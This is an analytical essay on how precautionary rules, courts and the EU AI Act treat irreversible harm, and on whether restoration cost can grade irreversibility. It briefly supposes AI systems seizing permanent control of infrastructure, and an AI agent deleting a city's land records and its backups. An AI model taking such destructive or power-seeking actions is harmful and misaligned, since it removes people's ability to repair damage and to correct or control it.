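# Irreversible harm and AI risk: the objection that every loss is irreversible, and graded accounts of irreversibility

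## Why precautionary rules single out irreversible harm

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Most of the well-known examples come from environmental law and public health, where the idea grew partly out of regret that regulators had often disregarded early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because they lacked proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

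Many precautionary rules call for extra caution where a harm would be irreversible. People apply the same idea in ordinary life when they take more care over a tattoo than over a haircut. The best-known version of the idea in law and policy comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who also stated the main objection to it, that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs one way. The idea now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the outcomes people fear from it would be permanent. How much caution irreversibility can justify depends on what the word means, and its meaning varies among existing rules.

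### The wording in treaties and statutes

The most quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Article 3 of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty of the same year, opens with the same condition, but it softens "shall" to "should" and adds that climate policies ought to secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost. San Francisco later adopted a city ordinance with nearly the same wording. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes all three texts.

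Read literally, the "or" in that formula lets in damage that is irreversible but slight as well as damage that is grave but temporary, and the Rio Declaration defines neither "serious" nor "irreversible". Once a threat qualifies, the rule's effect is fairly modest. Governments lose one excuse for inaction, but they still have to decide what to do. At the 1998 Wingspread conference, a group of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a much more demanding rule. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Irreversibility plays no part in it, whereas the Rio rule is limited to threats of "serious or irreversible" damage.

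American law has an older and different use of the word "irreversible". The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. As the text stood in March 2026, the statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" involved in the action. Congress added the word "Federal" in 2023; the earlier clause, which Sunstein quotes, covered resources in general.

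This is a duty to disclose, so an agency that has properly described an irreversible commitment may still make it. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in September, would have written into the statute that it prescribes a procedure and mandates no particular outcome. President Trump signed the legislation on December 3, 2026, the date of the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Disclosure does have some force through its timing, however, because courts have insisted that agencies prepare their statements early enough to consider the environmental effects before committing themselves.

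### Sunstein's two principles

Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle goes further than disclosure. Under this principle, regulators who face a loss that would be irreversible, but don't know its timing, size or likelihood, should be willing to spend money or impose a restriction or delay now to keep the ability to prevent the loss later. The model is an option in finance, where a buyer pays for a right that may never be worth using. Regulators can still prevent the loss if it turns out to be large, but if it turns out to be minor, what they gave up is wasted. Sunstein uses the term "irreversibility premium" for the amount worth spending because the harm is irreversible, beyond what its size alone would justify.

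Climate change is Sunstein's main case. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. When Sunstein was writing, projections of warming by 2100 ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 degrees Celsius, and experts disagreed about how much damage any given amount of warming would cause. Despite this uncertainty, Sunstein proposes to "act, then learn" rather than "wait and learn", which would mean funding research first and cutting emissions when the evidence is firmer. Gases accumulate during the wait, and better-informed regulators may later find that they can no longer reverse the result, or can do so only at great expense.

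The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is a separate rule, under which regulators should take strong measures against a catastrophic worst-case scenario even when they cannot say how probable it is. It is based on the size of the harm, whereas the principle for irreversible harm is based on permanence. A worldwide depression might be catastrophic and still end within a decade, while the extinction of an obscure beetle species is permanent but few people would call it a catastrophe.

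The principles also differ in the benefit they seek from precaution. A regulator who follows the irreversible-harm principle takes precautions to preserve flexibility, which is valuable only if somebody will learn something and can act on it. The catastrophic-harm principle is meant to protect against the worst case, and that protection is valuable even if nobody ever learns anything more.

### Uncertainty and the worst case

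Both principles assume that regulators lack good probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can list the possible outcomes and attach a probability to each, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities. A roulette wheel presents risk, while John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Many real cases lie in between, as when experts can say only that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 10%. In a worse condition, which decision theorists call ignorance, people cannot even list everything that might happen.

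The distinction matters because the standard method of choosing under risk needs probabilities. The method is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total. Under uncertainty, those probabilities are unavailable. One rule that works without them is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin requires only that people can rank the outcomes from better to worse.

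Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule, as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One option yields 7 units of value in one scenario and 6 in another, while a second option yields 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first option because its worst outcome is better, giving up a possible gain of 8 units to avoid a possible loss of 1. That looks like excessive caution unless the drop from 6 to 5 would be terrible.

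The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, accepted that it suits only special circumstances. He named three conditions that make it reasonable:

- The chooser has no probabilities, or only very insecure ones.
- The chooser cares little about anything to be gained above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The options that maximin rules out have outcomes that one could hardly accept.

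Rawls thought the case for the rule strongest where all three hold to a high degree.

In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle. He illustrates it with a choice between two options when you know nothing about the odds. Under the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin recommends the second option, and nearly everyone would agree, because the extra $50 is trivial compared with being shot. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million and the slap was almost certain, the first option might well be better.

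Gardiner adds a requirement that the feared outcome be realistic, so that policy is not based on merely imaginable disasters. He argues that climate change meets the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the large cost of stabilizing emissions. His argument depends heavily on the requirement that people care little for the forgone gains, and Sunstein doubts that real policy disputes often meet it.

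None of these conditions requires the harm to be irreversible. Being shot may be permanent, but the example works because being shot is terrible. If the first option instead carried a risk of a small permanent scar, most people could accept that outcome, and the argument for maximin would fail. In Gardiner's principle, permanence therefore matters only to the extent that it helps make an outcome unacceptable. In Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle, it matters for a different reason, related to what regulators may later learn.

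### Three jobs for irreversibility

Irreversibility can serve three purposes in a precautionary rule, and an account of the term that suits one purpose may not suit another.

Irreversibility can trigger a precautionary rule. In the Rio Declaration and the climate convention, the rule applies only to threats described as "serious or irreversible". A trigger must separate harms that count from harms that do not. If every loss is irreversible in some sense, a trigger that relies on that sense excludes nothing.

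Irreversibility can add to the weight of a harm that the decision-maker would count anyway. The philosopher David Resnik holds that people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, and he judges seriousness partly by whether the damage is reversible. This approach does not need a sharp line between reversible and irreversible harms, because weight comes in degrees. But it risks double counting. A harm that lasts for centuries is already larger than one that lasts a year, so anyone who has included its full duration in its size needs a further reason to give it extra weight for being permanent.

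Finally, irreversibility can justify waiting for information before taking a step that cannot be undone. Sunstein's option rests on this reasoning, and so, to some extent, does the American courts' insistence on early environmental statements. The step to delay is the irreversible one. In the climate case, that is the continued build-up of greenhouse gases, so the argument favors early action by regulators. The argument also depends on the prospect of learning more. If an irreversible harm is already well understood, there may be excellent reasons to avoid it, but the hope of better information is not one of them.

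### Stopping a technology and undoing its effects

When the threat comes from a technology, "irreversible" can describe either the use of the technology or the harm that its use causes. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017), the philosopher of technology Jan Peter Bergen treats the two separately. Bergen starts from the view that a new technology is a kind of experiment on society, since laboratories and field tests can never reveal all of its effects and much of the learning happens after its introduction. A responsible experimenter must be prepared to find that the experiment should not continue. Bergen therefore calls a technology reversible only if people can stop its further development and deployment and can also undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic.

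A technology that fails the first condition involves irreversible deployment, meaning that nobody can stop or withdraw it once its use has begun. One that fails the second involves irreversible damage, meaning harm that remains even after withdrawal. A technology can involve one without the other. A country can close all its nuclear power stations and still have waste to look after, while the standard keyboard layout is very hard to replace but does little harm.

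Nuclear waste disposal shows both failures. The usual plan for high-level radioactive waste is to bury it deep in stable rock, where it will remain dangerous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on how the fuel was used and processed. Policy makers have paid growing attention to keeping the waste retrievable, but Bergen (2016) concludes in *Reversible Experiments* that geological disposal does not count as reversible.

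Burying high-level waste would now be difficult to stop, largely because decades of development have locked the approach in. This irreversibility comes more from institutions and past decisions than from physics. The consequences of burial are hard to undo for a different reason. Burial contains the waste but does not remove its radioactivity, and no existing technique can make high-level waste harmless. If one were developed later, the waste would already be sealed deep underground, where it would be difficult to treat. Bergen concludes more broadly that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the particular technology and its setting.

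Shutting down a technology ends its deployment but does not necessarily undo its damage. A reliable way to shut it down is therefore very useful if its harms build up slowly, because people can notice them and stop, but helps little if the first serious failure does permanent damage.

### Why AI raises the question

Most harms from AI allow for correction. A company can withdraw a faulty model, and a bank can reconsider a loan it refused because of a model's error. But in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement by researchers and company heads that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction from AI has no agreed probability, and there are no past cases from which to estimate one. It would be irreversible and catastrophic, so it seems to fall under both of Sunstein's principles.

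The idea of a social experiment assumes that somebody will be there afterwards to learn from the result. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, engineers could study the reactors and governments could change the rules. Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. In the case of permanent disempowerment, where humanity survives but loses its influence over its own future for good, people might understand the mistake but would be unable to correct it.

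## The objection that every loss is irreversible

Before defending a special rule for irreversible harm, Sunstein concedes that the idea is in one sense unhelpful, because time is linear and all losses are therefore irreversible. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, Jones will never get that working time back. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will have the oil in the years when it would otherwise have been available. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) attributes the problem to "the flow of time" and extends the discussion to public health and medicine.

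Nobody thinks that an afternoon of tennis calls for a precautionary principle. But if the tennis is irreversible in the same sense as the extinction of a species, a rule that asks for extra caution about irreversible losses seems to cover both. In steps, the argument is:

1. Time runs one way, so nobody can make an event that has happened not have happened.
2. Every loss is an event that happens at some time.
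3. Every loss is therefore irreversible.
4. A property that every loss has cannot show which losses deserve extra caution.
5. Irreversibility therefore cannot show which losses deserve extra caution.

Sunstein accepts the first three steps but not the conclusion, and looks for a better sense of the word "irreversible". In *Irreversible loss* (2022), the political theorist Kai Spiekermann answers the full argument, which concludes that the notion of irreversibility is empty.

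The Alaskan example differs slightly from the tennis example because the delay might itself be a precaution. Regulators who postpone drilling to protect a landscape also cause an irreversible loss in this sense, so a rule against irreversible losses would require them both to drill and not to drill.

### How the description decides the answer

Sunstein's other examples raise a deeper difficulty, which is that reversing a decision doesn't change what has already happened. A couple who spend July in Greece can go somewhere else next year, but they can never spend that July differently. A couple who divorce will still have been married for the years before, even if the law makes divorce easy. If the government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, it can tear up the road later, but nobody will have used the land for anything else that May.

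According to Sunstein, whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. The government can undo "putting a road on this land" but not "putting a road on this land in May", even though both phrases describe the same act. Every act is irreversible by definition if people describe it narrowly enough, as being and doing exactly what it is and does.

Broad descriptions make losses look reversible. Felling an old forest is irreversible if those particular trees are what matters, but if tree cover is what matters, planting will restore it within decades. Even an extinction looks temporary to someone who counts only the number of species on Earth, since new species evolve over millions of years. An advocate could therefore describe almost any loss as either reversible or irreversible without saying anything false.

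This is more troubling than the argument about time, which at least gives the definite answer that every loss is irreversible. If Sunstein is right about descriptions, we can't say whether a loss is irreversible until somebody has chosen how to describe it.

### Events and states

The numbered argument fails because it applies "irreversible" to both events and states of affairs. An event, such as an oil spill, happens at a particular time, and nothing later can change the fact that it happened. A state of affairs can hold, stop holding and then hold again, so a bay that was clean before the spill may become clean again.

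Steps 1 and 3 are true of trivial irreversibility, the sense in which every event is irreversible. But the Rio Declaration is about irreversible damage, and damage is a state in which something is in worse condition than it was. Sunstein likewise takes environmentalists to mean permanent or nearly permanent changes in environmental conditions. The first three steps don't show that every damaged state is permanent, and many damaged states end. If "irreversible" keeps one meaning throughout, either step 3 is false or the conclusion concerns only trivial irreversibility, which no treaty's drafters had in mind.

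Separating the two sorts the examples fairly well. Jones can work tomorrow, and the government can remove the highway. The Alaskan oil stays in the ground, so people can still have it five years late. Sunstein also mentions air pollution that kills 200 people a year. Those deaths also make it impossible to return to the earlier state, whereas 200 people who only fell ill might recover.

Even reversible harms leave some permanent loss. If the bay takes ten years to recover, the people who live beside it lose ten summers of fishing for good. A sensible regulator would count that loss, but it has a size and a length, so it is already part of the harm's severity and does not make a ten-year harm permanent.

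A defender of the objection can reply that a state may include its history. "Never having been married" is a state, and divorce does not restore it. Replanting a logged forest does not make it a forest that was never logged. These descriptions are legitimate, and sometimes they capture what people care about, as when someone values a forest because nobody has touched it. In other cases the history doesn't matter to people. Few mind, for example, that a field once had a shed on it. Anyone who describes states this way therefore has to say when the history matters.

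Separating events from states answers the argument from time, but part of Sunstein's objection survives because people still have to choose which state counts. Sunstein remarks that a destroyed refrigerator, like a dead animal, is destroyed forever. For most households, though, the state that counts is having a working refrigerator, and a new one restores it. Few families would think that a new dog restores what they lost when their old one died.

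They also have to decide how close a return to the earlier position must be. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore that position, or if something can be done but "it is not enough". He adds that outsiders may never be able to know whether it is enough. The answer depends partly on what the people affected had reason to value, not only on physical facts.

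### Thermodynamic, medical and economic senses

The word "irreversible" also has several technical meanings, which make the choice harder to notice. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) found thermodynamic, medical and economic senses in writing on sustainable development and precaution. For each, Manson asked what kind of thing it applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement.

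The thermodynamic sense of irreversibility applies to physical processes. It comes from nineteenth-century debates about heat and is closely tied to entropy, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out. A freezer can turn a melted ice cube back into ice, but it uses electricity and warms the kitchen, so the world as a whole does not return to its earlier condition. By this standard nearly every real process is irreversible, including many that people undo every day. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes this sense as carrying no value judgement.

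Someone could restate Sunstein's objection in terms of thermodynamics, but the answer would be much the same. Melted ice can be refrozen, and for most purposes getting the ice back is what counts. Physics also has no single meaning of irreversibility to appeal to, since *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* distinguishes three.

The medical sense applies to the condition of a living body, such as blindness or a stopped heart. *"Irreversibility" and the Modern Understanding of Death* summarizes the philosopher John Lizza's argument that three factors affect whether a condition is irreversible: the person's physical state, including whether the body can heal itself or respond to resuscitation; external conditions, such as the available medical technology; and what individuals and societies decide to do. A cardiac arrest that doctors could reverse in a hospital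 may be irreversible on a mountainside. In ordinary medical talk, the word usually also carries a value judgement, because the comparison is with health, which people regard as better than its absence.

In the economic sense, an investment is irreversible to the extent that its costs are sunk, meaning that the investor cannot get them back. Sunstein's examples include spending on advertising and on factory improvements. Vehicles and office computers are partly irreversible because they usually resell for much less than they cost, while opening a bank account or buying bonds is reversible. If a firm pays $30,000 for a van and can resell it for $20,000, a third of the cost is sunk. This sense allows for degrees and is mostly descriptive, since an irreversible investment may still be an excellent one. But it relies on a market price for what the investor gets back, and some things, such as a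 drained marsh, have no resale price.

Environmental rules use "irreversible" in all three senses. A person who warns of irreversible damage to a lake makes a claim about physical processes, compares the lake with a condition regarded as healthy, and often implies that repair would cost too much. Someone else can accept the physical claim but reject both the standard of health and the judgment about cost.

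### How environmental scientists use the word

Buhr and colleagues investigated what environmental scientists mean by irreversibility. They searched three databases twice in 2023 for natural-science articles on human-caused environmental changes and found 14,705 records after removing duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices, until they were finding little more that was relevant. They then examined 996 articles in full.

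Only 91 of the 996 articles used "irreversible", "reversible" or the related nouns substantively, meaning that the terms played a key part in the argument, rationale or results. Another 319 used the words in passing, and 267 did not use them. Of the 91, 68 (74.7%) gave no explicit definition, even though about half of the 91 used irreversibility or reversibility as a main category of analysis.

The figure somewhat overstates the confusion. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may share a definition they see no need to write down, and 54.9% of the 91 articles did describe the change on a scale of decades, centuries or millennia. The review also left out books and research on combined social and ecological systems, so it cannot show how lawyers or economists use the term. But precautionary rules depend on readers outside the field, who have no access to an unwritten definition.

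The review found two main senses. In the relative sense, a change is irreversible in relation to human concerns or a chosen time horizon, and might reverse over a longer period. In the categorical sense, no reversal is possible. Buhr and colleagues give extinction, total collapse and heavy water pollution as examples of the categorical sense. Water pollution fits badly, since people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers. Even when "irreversible" is supposed to mark an absolute limit, its meaning seems to shift toward "very bad and very hard to fix".

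Some of the definitions in the review make the necessary choices openly. Schwinger and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if the world emitted too much carbon dioxide and later removed the excess. They call an aspect of the Earth system reversible if its average state afterwards lies within the natural variability of a reference case in which the excess never occurred. This definition specifies both the state to compare against and how close the system must come to it. Kim and colleagues (2022) instead ask whether the climate can return to its initial state. If the reference case itself includes a lot of warming, the climate may meet the first standard but remain too far from its initial state to meet the second.

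Neither definition is mistaken, but they answer different questions, and a policy maker who reads only that the change is "reversible" will not know which one was answered. Rosier and colleagues (2021) needed two terms, "irreversible" and "permanently irreversible", for two different kinds of change.

Many scientists also use the word as a warning. Of the 319 articles that used it only in passing, 65.3% did not specify what it meant, and 38.1% contained a warning. Buhr and colleagues conclude that in this field irreversibility has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. This is not necessarily a fault, but it makes the label's practical effect hard to predict. Calling the loss of an ecosystem irreversible may persuade officials to protect it or that repairing it would waste money. In debates about climate engineering, people have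 used the prospect of irreversible change to argue for large and risky interventions.

### Permanence without gravity

Even if everyone agrees on which state counts and how close a return to it must be, permanence isn't a sufficient reason for caution. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but doesn't justify special precautions. The loss is more than trivially irreversible, since the tooth doesn't grow back, but it doesn't matter much, and many people are glad to be rid of the tooth.

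The same holds for the environment. A minuscule permanent change in global temperature would not justify expensive precautions if it did little or no harm, and neither would the loss of a very small forest with no wildlife. Spiekermann (2019), in *Irreversible Losses*, compares losing the Great Barrier Reef with filling in a local pond. The pond's loss might be just as irreversible, but people worry about it much less. Spiekermann infers that explaining why irreversible loss is bad requires a substantial theory of what will be valuable to future generations.

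At a minimum, then, the change must be for the worse and reach a certain size. Sunstein therefore suspects that irreversibility often works only as "a kind of amplifier" of severity. Similarly, an American court will not grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, unless the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely without it. The harm must also be serious. If irreversible environmental harm works in the same way, Sunstein writes, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is part of the precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, or at least of one for significant harm.

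A simple calculation shows why the suspicion is hard to dismiss. Suppose pollution reduces a town's well-being by 5 units a year. The total loss is 20 units if the pollution lasts 4 years and 2,000 if it lasts 400. The larger total already includes the extra 396 years, so adding an irreversibility premium only because the harm lasts longer would count those years twice. The same reasoning explains why losing a wisdom tooth is a minor harm even though it is permanent, since a yearly harm of nearly zero remains small when added up over a lifetime.

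Sunstein finds two concerns besides duration in talk of irreversible harm: the value of keeping choices open and the loss of goods that have no real substitute. Either might justify a premium that duration cannot.

### Four tests for a graded account

Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum and asking how much reversing an effect would cost, rather than whether people can reverse it. This fits everything above, but cost is only one possible scale, and any scale must meet four requirements to guide precaution.

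A graded account of irreversibility must separate grave cases from everyday ones. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan because of an AI model's error, it can grant the loan a month later, but the applicant will never recover that month. Permanent disempowerment would also take away something that people could never recover. A grading that ranks these two losses close together still treats trivial irreversibility as serious.

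A graded account of irreversibility must measure something other than severity. One test is to compare two harms with the same total severity, such as a large loss that lasts a year and a much smaller one that never ends. If the account grades them differently, we can then ask whether that difference matters for what people should do. A measure that always ranks harms in the same order as severity may be accurate, but it cannot justify giving irreversible harms extra weight.

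A graded account of irreversibility must give a reason for extra caution. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, observes that most people would intuitively take more care over losing an asset for good than over losing one that somebody could recreate. That intuition needs an explanation, and Spiekermann offers three reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses: prudence favors keeping options open under uncertainty, people care about preserving some goods beyond their own lifetimes, and present generations may have duties to future ones. These reasons do not all support the same scale. The first concerns what people may later choose, so it gives little support to a scale that measures only how long damage lasts.

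Finally, people must be able to judge it in advance. This is hard because "irreversible" is a claim about the whole future, and no observation made today can confirm that something will never return. New techniques can also change how a loss is classified. Some researchers hope to bring back extinct species, which would move the standard example of a categorical loss into the relative class. According to Rosier and colleagues, scientists without prior knowledge of a system generally cannot tell whether it has passed a tipping point except by removing the pressure on it and watching whether it recovers. That experiment is reasonable in a computer model, but regulators who relied on it in the real world would have to let the damage happen first. A usable grading therefore has to rest on evidence they can gather beforehand, such as how similar systems have recovered and what repair would take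 with existing methods.

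## Grading by the cost of restoration

One reply to the objection is to grade a harm by how much it would cost to undo, as Sunstein suggests. Some harms are prohibitively expensive to undo, and others, such as deaths from air pollution, cannot be undone at any price. Sunstein thinks precautions should follow the same scale. Precautions against climate change, for example, should be strongest if it cannot be reversed, weaker if reversing it would be very expensive, and weaker still if reversing it would be easy.

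The scale handles trivial irreversible losses well. When a bank corrects a wrongly refused loan, the month the applicant lost adds only modestly to the cost of restoration.

### Working out the effective loss

People who suffer a harm can either live with it or repair it, and if they are sensible they do whichever costs them less. The effective loss is therefore the smaller of two amounts:

- (a) the loss if nobody repairs anything
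- (b) the cost of the repair, plus the losses people suffer while it is under way, plus whatever the repair cannot bring back

Suppose an AI agent wipes a city's land records. If the city does nothing, its residents lose 100 units through disputes and failed property sales. But staff can rebuild most of the register from old backups and paper deeds for 20. Sales stall while they work, which adds a loss of 5, and some entries had no other copy, which adds a loss of 10. Repair therefore comes to 20 + 5 + 10 = 35. This is less than 100, so the city repairs the register, and its effective loss is 35.

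The formula also shows when a harm that people could reverse becomes permanent in practice. The city loses 100 units if it lives with the damage. If it rebuilds, it still loses 5 units during the work and 10 for good, so rebuilding is worthwhile only if it costs less than 85. At a cost of 90, the total loss would be 105, and the city would do better not to rebuild. Above 85, the residents lose the same amount whether rebuilding would cost 90 or 9,000, or is physically impossible. Sunstein's ranking, which calls for more caution about harms that are impossible to repair than about those that are very expensive to repair, therefore holds only when somebody would actually carry out the expensive repair.

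### Why the grade collapses into severity

Now suppose a second accident destroys a collection of recordings worth 35 units, and no copies exist. The effective loss is also 35, the same as for the land records, even though the city can restore most of those records and none of the recordings. A regulator who goes by effective loss would pay the same to prevent either accident, so the irreversibility premium would be zero.

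This is a serious weakness, because a graded account of irreversibility has to measure something other than severity. Restoration cost matters to the regulator as one factor in how large a harm is, just as the number of people affected does. Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion, calling irreversibility in this sense simply an aspect of seriousness.

A defender could switch from the effective loss to a ratio, the share of the original loss that remains after the best available repair. The ratio is 0.35 for the land records and 1 for the recordings. This distinguishes the two cases but gives no reason to treat them differently, because the formula has already counted everything the two sets of victims lose. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of a loss, so a lost wisdom tooth scores 1, the same as the recordings. If the defender accounts for size by multiplying the original loss by the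 ratio, the result is the effective loss again, which is 100 × 0.35 = 35 for the land records.

Uncertainty about the repair looks like a better reason for extra caution. Before the accident, the city can't be sure that its old backups work. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that staff will spend the 20 units and fail, so that the city also suffers the full loss of 100. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 120 = 52. An untested repair therefore justifies noticeably more precaution than a proven one, and anyone who calls a harm reversible ought to say whether people have ever reversed one like it. But the extra precaution is justified by the larger expected loss, so the city would pay just as much to avoid an irreparable accident with a loss of 52.

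Restoration cost helps people decide where to spend money, but it doesn't give them a separate reason for caution. If a second set of backups cut the cost of rebuilding from 20 to 10 and saved the entries that had no other copy, the effective loss would fall from 35 to 15. With a 5% chance of such an accident each year, the backups would be worth up to one unit a year. Restoration cost is also easier to judge in advance than most properties of a harm, at least for familiar accidents, because people can study past repairs and rehearse new ones.

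### Compensation is not restoration

The city might compensate the affected owners instead of rebuilding the register. If it pays them 100 units, they may be no worse off, but the taxpayers are 100 units poorer and the records are still missing. It would be a mistake to count this as a repair in the formula, because the payment only transfers the loss to other people.

Compensation is sometimes also restoration. Restoration includes bringing back a state as good as the earlier one, and a payment does this if people lost money or something they can replace with money. Parents whose child has died may also receive a large award, and may need it, but no one would say that it repairs their loss.

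The confusion matters most when whoever decides whether to take a risk pays only the compensation. A harm may cost a company only what its insurer and the courts make it pay, which can't exceed what it owns. A harm far larger than the company's assets would therefore cost it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

### Restoration needs a restorer

The formula assumes that someone will be there to choose between living with the damage and repairing it. Extinction leaves no one to make that choice, so amount (b) no longer describes a possible outcome, and the effective loss is all of amount (a).

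Permanent disempowerment is harder to grade, because the means of repair might survive. Power stations, laboratories and armies could all remain in working order, under the control of AI systems or a small group of people unwilling to give them up. The estimated cost of returning control to everyone else might be modest, but it is irrelevant if the people willing to pay it have no way to act and those in control refuse.

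Less extreme harms can also damage the means of repair. The city's estimate of 20 units holds only if the agent did not delete the backups along with the register. If it deleted both, the city loses the cheap repair just when it needs it. Estimates of restoration cost should therefore be based on conditions after the harm, when staff, records, money and public order may all be in short supply. A society that can no longer repair things will also suffer more from every later accident. Another accident like the land-records failure would cost it 100 units rather than 35.

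### Irreparable harm in American courts

Judges regularly have to decide in advance whether they will be able to repair a loss. They do this when one side asks for a preliminary injunction, usually to stop the other from doing something before the court has settled who is right. The court considers how likely the applicant is to win and what irreparable harm each side would suffer if the early ruling proved wrong. The court itself would repair the loss, mainly by awarding money, so "irreparable" roughly means beyond what a final judgment could put right.

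Some appeals courts once presumed that environmental damage was irreparable. Under the disclosure rules of the National Environmental Policy Act, an inadequate environmental study was enough to raise this presumption and made an injunction likely. The Supreme Court refused to make injunctions automatic in a 1982 case about the Navy discharging ordnance into the sea without a permit during weapons training. Five years later, in *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell*, it expressly rejected the presumption as contrary to the traditional practice of weighing each case.

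The Gambell decision nevertheless helped environmental plaintiffs considerably. The Court said that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages" and is often permanent or at least long-lasting, "i.e., irreparable". Where such injury is likely, the balance of harms will usually favor an injunction. This reasoning groups harms that money can't remedy with harms that last, but a harm can be one without being the other. Money may not remedy a harm that nature repairs in a year, yet it can remedy a permanent loss of income very well. Sunstein notes that the Court never explained its claim about money damages, and finds its suggestion about permanence too simple.

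Irreparability in Gambell comes in degrees, as the words "seldom", "often" and "long duration" imply, but the court's decision is yes or no. Judges first ask whether a later judgment could remedy the harm, and then weigh how bad the harm would be for each side. This separates irreparability from severity better than the restoration-cost formula does.

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, took the analysis further in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). He argued that the harm the disclosure law is meant to prevent is the added risk to the environment when officials decide without the information the law requires. A late environmental study may do little good, because officials are much less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they have just begun. Breyer attributed this partly to psychology. As construction goes on, demolition becomes more expensive and officials become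 more reluctant to pay for it. An estimate of restoration cost that covers only machinery and labor leaves out that reluctance.

Bray (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, sets aside the traditional tests and identifies three things a preliminary injunction can do: protect the remedies the court may want to order at the end, preview its final decision, or make that decision early. Bray considers the last unnecessary, since other procedures can do it, and the preview useful only where mistakes do little harm and transactions are inexpensive. Protecting remedies is useful when one party can use the delay of litigation to narrow them. For instance, a developer who expects to lose at trial has a strong incentive to demolish the disputed building before the court rules.

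On this view, a loss calls for early action if it would take away a remedy, and a judge can ask whether it would without first deciding how large the loss is. This improves on measuring cost, but it does so by considering the choices that remain instead of the cost of repair. Brooks (2023) makes this shift explicit, arguing that preliminary hearings are distinctive because the court has a chance to reconsider, and that judges should therefore weigh the option value of their early rulings.

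Restoring the earlier position may also mean taking away what someone gained. *Irreparable Benefits* (2007), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, points out that courts look for irreversible losses from a mistaken ruling but ignore irreversible gains. If a judge wrongly lets a company carry on, its rival may suffer a loss that no later award can make good, and the company may keep an advantage that the court cannot take back. The formula for effective loss also leaves out such gains, because it counts only what the victims lose.

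The term "irreparable harm" can also lose its meaning through overuse. Yaradi (2026), in *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"*, criticizes the idea that the government suffers irreparable harm whenever a district court blocks one of its actions. The Supreme Court first put this idea forward in 2012 and expanded it in *Trump v. CASA* in 2025. The government can't recover the months in which its policy was on hold, but the same is true of every delay, so this reasoning comes very close to trivial irreversibility. If every blocked policy counts, judges can't use the test to identify which blocks do serious damage.

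### "Easily corrigible or reversible" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, many of which are listed in Annex III. *Article 7* lets the European Commission add a use to that list if it falls within an area Annex III already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already listed. When judging that risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how far the outcome of using the system is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available.

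The Act's criterion for reversibility is a version of restoration cost. "Easily" refers to effort rather than possibility, "the extent to which" allows for degrees, and the reference to technical solutions makes the answer depend on what people can do at the time. A separate criterion covers severity, including the intensity of the harm and the number of people it could affect. The Act also separates compensation from restoration to some extent. When the Commission considers whether existing law offers effective redress, it must exclude claims for damages, so a victim's right to sue for money does not make a system count as less risky.

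The same clause then makes the scale largely ineffective by providing that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Only those harms can justify adding a use to the list, so every harmful outcome that the Commission has to assess counts as not easily reversible. So would the harmful outcomes of the uses already listed, which are the standard of comparison. The Commission could still treat some outcomes as harder to reverse than others, since "not easily" covers everything from harm that takes a month's work to reverse to harm that is impossible to reverse, but the Act supplies no scale for doing so.

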